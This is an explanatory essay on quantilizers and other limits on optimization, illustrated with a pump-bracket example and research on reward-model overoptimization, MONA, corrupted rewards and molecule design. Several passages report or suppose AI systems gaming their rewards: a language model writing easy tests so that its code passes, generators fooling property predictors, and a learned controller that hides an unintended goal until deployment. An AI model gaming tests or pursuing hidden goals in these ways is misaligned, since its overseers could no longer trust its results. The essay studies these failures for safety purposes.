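Suppose a pump mount has five parts, and a separate 0.1-quantilizer chooses each one, favoring low weight. Any part from the lightest tenth of its options is sound on its own, but a mount made entirely of such parts shakes loose. Engineers who chose each part independently would build such a mount once in 100,000 times, but the five quantilizers build one every time. A single 0.1-quantilizer that ranked complete mounts by total score would return one once in 10,000 runs.

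Taylor analyzed the same problem as a repeated game in which a player twice names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that amount. With q = 1/8 in each game, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1, for an average total of 1.875. Harm that depends on the pair of numbers can be up to 64 times as high as under the reference distribution. Quantilizing the pair with q = 1/8 instead means choosing among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average total falls to 1.67, but harm can be at most 8 times as high as under the reference distribution. Taylor concludes, according to MIRI's summary, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

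If each game's harm depends only on that game, separate quantilizers also keep the total within 8 times the reference level. Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous. In one example, an AI buys or sells a share every minute, and another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1. After a million decisions, that computer runs the record as a program. A conventional trader is equally likely to buy or sell, so no policy can more than double the probability of any single decision. The whole sequence could still be the code for a dangerous AI. Separate quantilizers would not write such a program, but a rule that limits only individual decisions would permit it.

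Ranking complete mounts also performs better for the same protection. To keep the overall cap at 10, five separate quantilizers would each need a q of 0.63. If the parts' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total score averages 2.99. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete mounts has the same cap and averages 3.92.

### Picking the best of many limited designs

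A customer can undo a limit by requesting many designs and keeping the one with the highest score. If the supplier runs a q-quantilizer independently for each of m requests, the customer can make a design up to m/q times as likely as it is in conventional practice. The table applies this bound to the bracket example with q = 0.1.

| Designs requested | Largest density ratio | Chance of keeping a loophole | Average score of sound brackets kept |
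|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |

This can happen without anyone intending it. If 100 suppliers each run a 0.1-quantilizer and buyers all choose the bracket with the highest advertised load, the effect is the same as when the customer requests 100 designs.

Extra selection can help if it uses better information than the score. For example, a customer could shake all 100 brackets on a vibrating rig and discard those that crack, which would remove the designs that exploit loopholes in the score.

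### Revising the last winner

Design teams usually start a new version from the previous one. Suppose a team runs a 0.1-quantilizer, uses the designs that pass as its new reference distribution, and repeats the process. Each round keeps the top tenth of what the previous round kept, so four rounds amount to running a 0.0001-quantilizer on the original distribution. In the bracket example, the chance of a loophole rises from 0.1% after one round to almost 100% after four.

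Repeated searches can remove the limit altogether if each round introduces new variations on the last winner. If each version may have arms 5% thinner than the last winner's, ten rounds can reduce a 10-millimeter arm to 6 millimeters, and twenty rounds can reduce it to 3.6. If engineers have never drawn such a bracket, their record provides no evidence about its failure rate. Suspension-bridge designers left out stiffening trusses in similarly gradual steps.

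The team can avoid this drift by measuring every round against the original distribution, because a reference that moved with each round would not limit the total change. Model training uses a comparable safeguard. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies loops in which people pick outputs they prefer and a model then trains on those outputs. It describes the fixed reference model in one common training method as an explicit anchor.

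### Limiting time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to long sequences of decisions. Kosoy's setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed list of states and its actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The one thing known about the penalties is that their average under a reference policy, such as a human operator's, is at most 1. The policy with the best guarantee, which Kosoy calls quantilal, maximizes

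average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in a state to the reference policy's time there)

where η is the weight on the penalty, and later times may count for less. The largest ratio matters because, in the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent has made most common relative to the reference.

This ratio does not multiply as the sequence gets longer. If a human operator runs a milling machine above its rated speed 1% of the time, a policy with a ratio of 10 does so at most 10% of the time, whether the job takes a day or a year. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows that linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can find such a policy exactly. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The user has to know the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state.

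This method assumes that states contribute to harm independently, so that total harm is the sum of their individual penalties. It therefore doesn't penalize a dangerous pattern spread across several states that are each harmless. An engineer can fix this by recording earlier choices in the state, so that each complete mount is a state with its own penalty. But with 100 options for each of five parts, there are 10 billion complete mounts, and a computation that is polynomial in the number of states becomes impractical.

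### Choosing among sources of reward

Random choice protects a search only if the options differ in the right way. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Their simplest quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

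Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose a fraction c of the states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and is worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ))

This guarantee is highest, at (1 − √c)², when δ is 1 − √c. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 on average. An agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost nothing under the same conditions.

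The agent can work without a record of human behavior, but it needs high-reward states to be plentiful and corrupt ones to be rare. It must also be able to reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues say is typically not the case outside toy problems.

If the robot can't stay in one state, choosing at random among high-reward policies is not a safe substitute. There may be thousands of routes to the shower that all score higher than anything else the robot can do. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose choosing among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, with larger sets more likely to be chosen. They say this version is impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every policy. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent spends most of its time traveling between rewarding states.

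They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and there were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes observed reward. The last column shows the average true reward from picking at random, with equal odds, among the goal and corrupt tiles.

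| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did better than Q-learning in every setting. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the quantilizer's results should have been close to the last column. But with one goal tile, they fell well short at the two higher thresholds, which suggests that the program did not choose evenly.

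### When the design is itself an optimizer

Many designs contain software that keeps making choices after installation. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its method in the agents it builds. Suppose a quantilizer designs an active mount, with a controller that adjusts a damper many times a second to minimize the vibration at a sensor. The limit applies only to the quantilizer's choice of controller, so the controller itself can search for the best damper settings as hard as its code allows.

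The 1/q limit still covers everything the controller does later, provided that the reference distribution's expected harm includes it.

This protection disappears when strong optimizers are common in the reference distribution. Suppose the task is to write a program that designs brackets, and 2% of the programs that engineers write return the highest scorer out of a million candidates. Those programs score best, so a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them, and that program nearly always returns a loophole. This happens even though the search stays within its limit. These programs give the reference distribution a failure rate of about 2%, and the quantilizer only limits failures to 100 times that rate, which is more than 100%.

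A search through a rich enough set of programs may also find one that optimizes a goal nobody chose. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a search for ways to make pizza that produces an optimizer whose goal is kneading dough. Pursuing that goal only has to give good results in the cases the search checks. A controller that learned to stop its sensor from moving might reduce vibration in every test, then clamp the sensor in place once it had the hardware to do so.

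A program that passes a test may still fail later. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1, some of which print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. No practical test is therefore long enough to clear every program, although short programs have less room for a hidden exception.

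A safer search would cover only designs that don't optimize, such as passive mounts or controllers with a fixed table of settings. If the controller must optimize, the engineer can build a separate cap into it. Comparing controllers by the settings they choose, as well as by their code, would help detect one that behaves unlike conventional controllers. If a controller can design another controller, the comparison must also cover the second one's choices, and each extra generation makes suitable candidates harder to sample.

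### One limit for the whole project

The practical remedy is to set one limit for the complete artifact and the whole project, measured from the original reference distribution. For a pump mount, that means quantilizing complete mounts instead of separate parts. Carey took this approach to games in theory, counting an entire policy as one choice so that q covered all its moves together.

Later selection counts toward the same limit. If a project permits a total density ratio of 100 and the customer will choose among ten designs, that choice can multiply probabilities by up to 10, which leaves a factor of 10 for producing each design. Each design can therefore come from a 0.1-quantilizer. If the team also plans three rounds of revision, the rounds must share that factor of 10. Split equally, each round can multiply probabilities by only about 2.15, so q must be about 0.46.

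This requires records that few projects have. Companies may know how often each part appears but have too few complete mounts on file to learn which parts engineers combine. Someone also has to count every design the team generates and discards, but a supplier can't count the designs a customer requested elsewhere.

The larger difficulty is lost performance. A single 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole sets of 500 brackets by total score would raise the average bracket's score by only 0.12 standard deviations. Using a separate 0.01-quantilizer for each bracket would raise it by 2.67, but could make a particular combination of 500 brackets up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

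Engineers can compromise by applying a joint limit only where failures could interact, such as among the parts of one mount or the pumps in one plant, and adding up expected failures everywhere else. They then have to judge, without knowing what the failures are, which designs could fail together. Even pumps in different cities could fail together if they rely on the same control software, because one update could push them all to a speed at which their brackets crack.

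## Setting the strength of the search and counting its cost

Someone has to choose a number for each limit, whether it covers one bracket or a whole plant. The number is q for a quantilizer, n for best-of-n, or the weight of a KL penalty. A stronger search finds better-scoring designs but allows more hidden failures. The performance gained from the extra risk depends on how true quality varies among conventional designs.

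### What each tenfold increase in risk buys

Suppose first that every design is sound, so its score equals its true quality. If quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a q-quantilizer returns designs with an average quality of φ(z)/q, where z is the score that a fraction q of designs exceed and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

The table compares this with a field where the best 1% of designs account for about two-thirds of the total value. In that field, the fraction of designs with quality above x shrinks like 1/x^1.1.

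| q | Largest possible increase in hidden failures | Average quality if normal (standard deviations) | Average quality if heavy-tailed (multiples of an average design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 1.75 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 100-fold | 2.67 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 1,000-fold | 3.37 | 534 |

When quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the first tenfold increase in risk raises average quality by 1.75σ, the second by about 0.9σ and the third by about 0.7σ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that every method faces similar diminishing returns. In the normal case, a search with a KL divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and this bound is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the bound is 3.03σ and the actual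 gain is 2.67σ. Doubling the bound takes four times as many nats, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1, for example, would have to go to q = 0.0001.

In the heavy-tailed case, each tenfold increase in risk multiplies quality by about eight, so staying at q = 0.1 for safety would give up nearly all of the available value. In general, if the fraction of designs with quality above x shrinks like 1/x^α, with α above 1, the average quality of the best fraction q is q^(−1/α) times the overall mean. As α approaches 1, the gain becomes nearly proportional to the risk. This assumes that the score correctly identifies the outstanding designs. If the scoring errors have the heavy tail instead, the top-ranked designs will score just as high but may have no value.

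An engineer who knew the cost of failure could calculate the best q directly. Suppose each standard deviation of bracket strength is worth $100 to the pump company and each cracked bracket costs $50,000. As before, one conventional bracket in 10,000 is a loophole, and loopholes outscore nearly everything else.

| q | Value of added strength | Expected loss from cracking | Net value per bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
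| 1 | $0 | $5 | −$5 |
| 0.5 | $80 | $10 | $70 |
| 0.1 | $175 | $50 | $125 |
| 0.05 | $206 | $100 | $106 |
| 0.01 | $264 | $500 | −$236 |

The company does best with q at about 0.1. But the calculation depends on the failure rate of conventional brackets and the cost of a failure, and the company knows neither for a failure that nobody has thought of.

### When a limit buys nothing

If the specification is complete and the score is accurate, there are no loopholes, and limiting the search only makes the result worse. A company whose score included vibration and every other requirement could take the best of a million brackets, at a little under 5, instead of settling for an average of 2.67.

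Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the example of Go, where the rules define winning exactly. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. If strong players would choose such a move once in 10,000 times, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their play would choose it at most once in 100. Farquhar and colleagues add that when the score might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a loophole, and people can't always tell which.

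A lower score does not necessarily mean that limiting optimization made the result worse, though. MONA is a training method that limits how far ahead an AI agent optimizes. It rewards each step partly for how useful an overseer expects the step to be, and ignores the rewards that later steps bring. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so it earned higher rewards than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

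Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to hurt performance in some cases, since an agent trained with it would probably not find a move like AlphaGo's. They consider today's risks limited, so they don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

### The overoptimization threshold

As a search gets stronger, true quality often rises and then falls, even though the score keeps rising. The overoptimization threshold is the strength at which true quality begins to fall. In the company's example, it is near q = 0.1. At lower values of q, the brackets carry more load on average but are worth less.

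Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then searched for responses that the smaller models scored highly.

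With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed the curve

d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if true quality peaks at n = 19, or about 2 nats, the curve implies that best-of-8,100 is no better than a single random draw. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

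Larger reward models and more training data made the search safer, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the researchers trained the language model with reinforcement learning instead of using best-of-n, it needed far more KL divergence both to improve and to overoptimize, so a budget in nats that suits one method doesn't carry over to another. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve true quality at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

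Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the score cannot explain the fall, because true quality would keep rising if that were the only error.

The threshold also appears in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve from Gao's reinforcement learning experiments fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

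Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of K or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, or making q one-tenth as large. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

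In all of these experiments, the judge making the comparisons had access to everything that counted as quality. If people compare brackets only by the load they carry, even a million comparisons provide no information about vibration, so they do not justify a stronger search.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues proved that the curve of average true quality has at most one turning point as the strength of a best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson search increases. The curve therefore has one of four shapes, depending on how true quality changes at the two ends of the ranking by score.

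| Average true quality as the search gets stronger | True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises with score | Rises with score |
| Rises, then falls (reward hacking) | Rises | Falls |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Keeps falling | Falls | Falls |

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows true quality to vary in any way along the ranking within fixed limits. Suppose only designs between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and those above the 99.9th, are sound. The chance that best-of-n returns a sound design then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 50 and rises to 99% at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality turns at most once along the ranking. The bracket example meets this condition, since quality rises with score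 until the loopholes at the top.

With a single peak, a program can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, works as follows for best-of-n:

1. Collect a sample of designs, each with its score and an independent measurement of its true quality.
2. Replace each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. Find the n at which the sum of quality × (1 + n × ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ over the sample is zero. This sum is proportional to the rate at which average quality changes with n.

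In the simplest example, true quality is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so the best designs are at about the 92nd percentile. A single draw averages 19% of the best possible quality. The average peaks at 68% when n is 12 or 13 and falls to 27% at n = 100.

They also ran two experiments with language models. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, altered the scores so that the highest ones were misleading, and used HedgeTune to find the peak. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In the second, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell, trying different settings was enough to find a good one. Some reward models gave scores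 that disagreed with true quality throughout, and for those the best setting was not to select at all.

The main limitation, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, is that HedgeTune needs measurements of true quality. They suggest getting these from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every candidate. This works only for failures the judge can detect. If the pump company calibrated HedgeTune with the static-load simulation, quality would appear to keep rising with n, and the program would recommend the largest n available. Even a vibrating rig might not be enough, because a calibration sample of 1,000 brackets has about a 90% chance of containing no loopholes. If the company could shake every candidate cheaply, it would do better to add the test to the search than to use it only to choose n.

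### Choosing q from the reliability of the score

Another approach derives the limit from how accurate the score is on conventional designs. Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, objects to setting q by how much harm users will accept, because users know neither how harm is distributed nor how much is too much. Gillen would instead start from a generalization bound, a proven upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like its training data. The search should then optimize only as hard as that bound justifies.

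The simplest way to set the strength of the search is to choose the q that maximizes Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers, which sample from the top-scoring fraction q of conventional designs. The guarantee is the average score of that fraction minus k/q, where k is the limit on the average scoring error among conventional designs. With normally distributed scores and k = 0.05 standard deviations, the guarantee is highest when q is about 0.1. If the score is ten times as accurate, the best q falls to about 0.014, and the guaranteed quality rises from 1.25 to 2.19 standard deviations.

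Gillen assumes a more detailed model, which gives a range of possible values for each option instead of a single score. The best search under that assumption is often a quantilizer, but it discards the very top of the ranking when the estimates there are too uncertain. This would help in the bracket example if the model gave a wide range of values for designs with slender arms.

Proven bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error rate to about 16% when the estimated true rate is 1.8%. If the pump company's true k were 0.005 but it could prove only an upper bound nine times as large, it would choose a q of about 0.1 instead of 0.014 and lose about 0.8 standard deviations of strength.

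Rare failures make it hard to set an upper limit on k by testing. The harm to the company from one cracked bracket equals the benefit of 500 standard deviations of strength, so one failure in 10,000 adds 0.05 to the average error. To show with 95% confidence that k is no higher than 0.05, the company would have to test about 30,000 conventional brackets without a single failure. After 1,000 tests without a failure, k could still be as high as 1.5, and the best q would be about 0.93, which is almost no selection. The tests also have to measure true quality, including performance under vibration.

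Farquhar and colleagues make a similar objection to existing limits. They write that the right quantile and reference distribution for a quantilizer are hard to determine. They also write that the strength of a KL penalty is hard to judge, especially if overseers can't detect reward hacking when it happens, and that distance from the starting policy isn't directly connected to danger. Gillen's method partly answers this objection because it replaces a guess about q with a measurement of the score's accuracy, but it still depends on the reference distribution and on someone who can recognize a bad result. Gillen also concedes that people will be tempted to bypass a limit that holds back a system's capabilities.

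### Forests planted for maximum yield

Physicists have studied what a system loses when its designers stop short of the best possible design. Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe a simplified forest in which a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A forester knows how likely a spark is at each point and arranges trees and firebreaks to maximize the yield, which is the average share of the land that still has trees after the fire.

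The best layouts have yields above 0.9, but only under the conditions the forester planned for. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. Optimization also concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches elsewhere. In a later version of the model, the best patch size in two dimensions is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3. A region where sparks are 1,000 times rarer therefore gets patches 100 times larger, and if sparks become common there, fires burn those larger patches. Carlson and Doyle note that designers can guard against such surprises by accepting a somewhat lower yield, and that engineers commonly just choose a design below the peak.

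*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) uses the same model to calculate how much average yield is lost by guarding against large fires. The forester maximizes the average of (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, this means minimizing the average loss. With a negative α, large fires count for much more than small ones, and losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Giving up less than 2% of the yield made very large fires far rarer and ruled out total loss.

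Newman and colleagues conjecture that smaller patches would also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks or a change in where sparks fall, but did not test this. They warn that the loss in performance could be larger in other models.

A forester placing firebreaks has an advantage over an engineer facing an unspecified failure. The forester knows that the harm will be a fire and that firebreaks contain it, and doesn't need to know where it will start. Moving a few firebreaks away from the best layout reduces yield only slightly, because yield changes slowly near its maximum. Quantilization doesn't use such information, so it lowers performance in every area.

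In the forest example, the yield lost by limiting the search also depends heavily on the reference distribution. Complete firebreaks are so rare in random plantings that a quantilizer sampling from random plantings would practically never find one at any reasonable q. If it sampled from foresters' own plans, which already include firebreaks, even q = 0.5 could give a high yield.

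## Tests on molecules, materials and wings

Measuring a new drug or material may take months of laboratory work, so many searches have to rely on existing measurements. In offline model-based optimization, a program looks for better designs using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured scores.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. A program fits a predictor to the past designs by minimizing its average squared error. It then takes a known design x and repeats the update

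x ← x + η × (gradient of the predicted score at x)

where the gradient is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and η sets the size of each step. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns the design it has reached. Nobody measures any design along the way, so nothing corrects the predictor if it is wrong.

Suppose the pump company has 300 brackets on file, all of the same weight, with arms 8 to 14 millimeters thick. In that range, making the arms a millimeter thinner adds 50 newtons to the static load a bracket can carry. The trend reverses below 7 millimeters, where the arms start to buckle, but no bracket on file is that thin. A predictor that extends the trend rates a bracket with 1-millimeter arms 350 newtons above the best one on file, so gradient ascent moves toward that design. If the predictor had underrated thin arms instead, the search would have avoided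 them. The errors that affect the result are therefore mostly overestimates, as in the winner's curse.

This bracket buckles under static load, which the specification covers. It could also crack from vibration, which the specification omits. Requiring arms at least 8 millimeters thick would prevent the buckling, because the company has good data on static load in that range. It would prevent the cracks only if brackets with such arms usually survive vibration, which the data don't cover. Experiments on offline searches mostly test whether staying near the data prevents errors like the buckling.

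### Ways of staying near the data

Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, make the predictor pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. During training, the program repeatedly runs a short gradient search on the current predictor, starting from past designs. It then adjusts the predictor to reduce

squared error on past designs + α × (average prediction for the designs the search found − average prediction for past designs)

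The added term lowers the predictions for designs that look good only because the predictor is extrapolating. In the example, the predicted load for 1-millimeter arms would fall until the search was unlikely to select them. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) note in *Diversity By Design* that Trabucco and colleagues tuned the strength of their constraint by hand. If α is too large, the search also misses real improvements.

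Generative methods learn which designs tend to have which scores, then draw new designs for a requested score. Kim and colleagues explain them with Bayes' rule:

p(design | score) ∝ p(design) × p(score | design)

The model is likely to generate a design if it resembles past designs and probably has the requested score. If the user requests any score in the top 1%, and the model estimates both factors exactly, the result is a 0.01-quantilizer. In practice, users often request a score higher than any on record. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then has to extrapolate beyond its data.

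A distance limit is simpler. The program measures how far each candidate is from the most similar past designs and rejects it if the distance is too large.

A KL penalty can also use past designs as its reference distribution. Yao and colleagues first weight the designs by e^(τ × score), so that better designs count for more, and then penalize divergence from this weighted distribution. Their main aim is variety, since a plain maximizer puts all its probability on the few designs with the top score. The weighting matters for safety too. Their penalty is β/τ per nat, so if the predictor is accurate, the best solution multiplies each past design's probability by a number proportional to

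e^(τ × score × (1 + 1/β))

With β = 1, the exponent is twice what the penalized search alone would produce. An engineer who wants a limit relative to the original designs has to account for both steps.

Yao and colleagues also train a neural network to distinguish new designs from past ones, and use it to limit how unfamiliar the new designs are on average. Like a KL budget, this limit still allows a few extreme designs because it applies only to the average.

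*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL penalty but changes what the search maximizes. For reliability, the search maximizes the average score of its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The best solution then makes designs below a threshold less likely and treats all designs above it alike. For discovery, the search maximizes the average score of its best outcomes, and the best solution exponentially favors designs above a threshold.

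This choice makes a large difference in the original bracket example. With a penalty weight of 1, the ordinary search returns a loophole 2.4% of the time, and its sound brackets score 1 on average. The reliability version, aimed at the worst tenth, has the same average but returns a loophole only 0.026% of the time, about as rarely as a matching quantilizer. The discovery version, aimed at the best tenth, returns a loophole about 7% of the time.

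### Molecules that fooled a predictor

In *PairIT*, Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a limit on distance. Their language model takes a molecule that lacks some property and writes variations that might have it. The properties included crossing from the blood into the brain and acting against HIV. Each task had between 517 and 1,420 training molecules.

After this basic training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the model further. The reward combined three things:

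- the rise in the predicted probability that the molecule has the property
- a bonus of 2 points if that probability exceeded one half
- the molecule's similarity to the starting molecule, multiplied by a weight

Similarity ran from 0 to 1 and measured how many structural features the two molecules had in common. For each starting molecule, the program generated 64 candidates and kept the best five. A second predictor, not used in the search, then tested whether these had the property. To count as a success, a molecule also had to be valid and absent from the training set.

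| Task | Success before reinforcement learning | With similarity limits | Without a similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing into the brain | 87% | 95% | 0% |
| Acting against HIV | 34% | 83% | 22% |

Without the similarity term, the model settled on molecules that fooled the first predictor and had almost nothing in common with the starting molecules. Either a moderate weight on similarity or a penalty on any molecule with a similarity below 0.2 prevented this.

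Training also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Lawrence and colleagues explain that it keeps the model's text close to what it wrote before, but does not directly keep the molecules chemically close to their starting points. The penalty was also very weak, since under the standard penalized objective a gain of 3 points can offset up to 300 nats of divergence at that weight. The researchers varied the similarity weight but not the KL weight, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well.

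Even the successful limit was loose, since the molecules' average similarity to their starting points was 0.23 on one task and 0.24 on the other, compared with about 0.1 for a random training molecule. Nobody made the molecules, and the success rates may be too high because both predictors learned from the same data and can share errors.

Another of their tasks shows how a search can appear to succeed by moving far from its starting point. Some drugs block hERG, a channel in the heart, and this can disturb the heart's rhythm. The task was to turn a molecule that blocks the channel into one that doesn't. The table compares five of the nine methods they tested.

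| Method | Success | Similarity to the starting molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping in known fragments | 10% | 0.74 |
| A language model with 7 billion parameters | 29% | 0.60 |
| PairIT with reinforcement learning | 40% | 0.39 |
| PairIT | 73% | 0.20 |
| PairIT, repeatedly revising its best results | 80% | 0.13 |

The pattern has exceptions, such as a method with 20% success at a similarity of 0.30. But an easy way to avoid blocking the channel is to replace the molecule with an unrelated one. A chemist who wants to remove a side effect also wants to keep the drug's benefit, which the success rate doesn't measure. Similarity is the only sign in these results that the new molecule might keep that benefit.

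### A sweep of KL penalties for OLED molecules

In *OLEDLM*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the KL penalty. They trained a language model to design molecules for organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which are common in screens. A user requests an excitation energy, which affects the color of the light, and an oscillator strength, which affects how efficiently the molecule emits it. The reward came from predictors of these two properties, trained on 9,000 molecules whose properties the researchers had calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a method from quantum chemistry.

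The table shows how far the molecules' predicted properties were from the requested values, with lower errors being better.

| Measure | No penalty | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.5 | KL weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy error (electronvolts) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Oscillator strength error | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Valid molecules | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| Distinct molecules | 84.2% | 88.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

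With no penalty, the model did best on oscillator strength and validity but produced the least variety. The energy error hardly changed. However, the same predictors supplied the reward and measured the errors, so if the unpenalized model had learned to exploit their mistakes, its errors in this table would have looked smaller. The sweep therefore shows that the penalty preserves variety, but not whether it prevents overrating.

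Wen and colleagues ran DFT calculations on 20 molecules from each of three models. The model trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL weight of 0.5, had an energy error of 0.26 and an oscillator strength error of 0.13. These errors were 0.25 and 0.15 when estimated with the predictors on a much larger sample, so there is no sign that the model was exploiting errors in the predictors. The same calculations on molecules from the unpenalized model would have shown whether the KL penalty prevented this.

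The most accurate of the three models had trained on the labeled examples for 20 rounds without reinforcement learning. Its DFT errors were only 0.14 and 0.08, but 42% of its valid molecules were copied from the labeled training set. Copying, the extreme case of staying near the data, gives reliable properties but no new molecules.

The project also found that when the reward included no penalty for invalid molecules, the model sometimes wrote chemically impossible ones that the predictors rated well, and only 88.5% of its output was valid. Adding the penalty raised this to 97.4% without changing the property errors. This loophole was easy to close because a program can check validity exactly.

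### Glider wings near the training set

Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, combined a distance limit with a check on the final designs. They simulated 150,000 combinations of wing shape and flight condition with Tornado, a fast program that estimates the airflow around a wing, and trained a predictor on the results. The search then worked as follows:

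1. Generate 16,384 wing shapes, spread evenly over the permitted dimensions, and consider each at three speeds.
2. Measure each wing's average distance from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training set, and reject it if that distance is greater than for 95% of a separate sample of wings from the same database. This removed 18% of the shapes.
3. Put a margin of error around each prediction, and keep a wing only if it would still meet the requirements for lift, stability and loads in the worst case.
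4. From the 2,998 wings that passed every test, find the 198 that no other wing beat on drag, bending load and directional stability together, and choose 20 of these.

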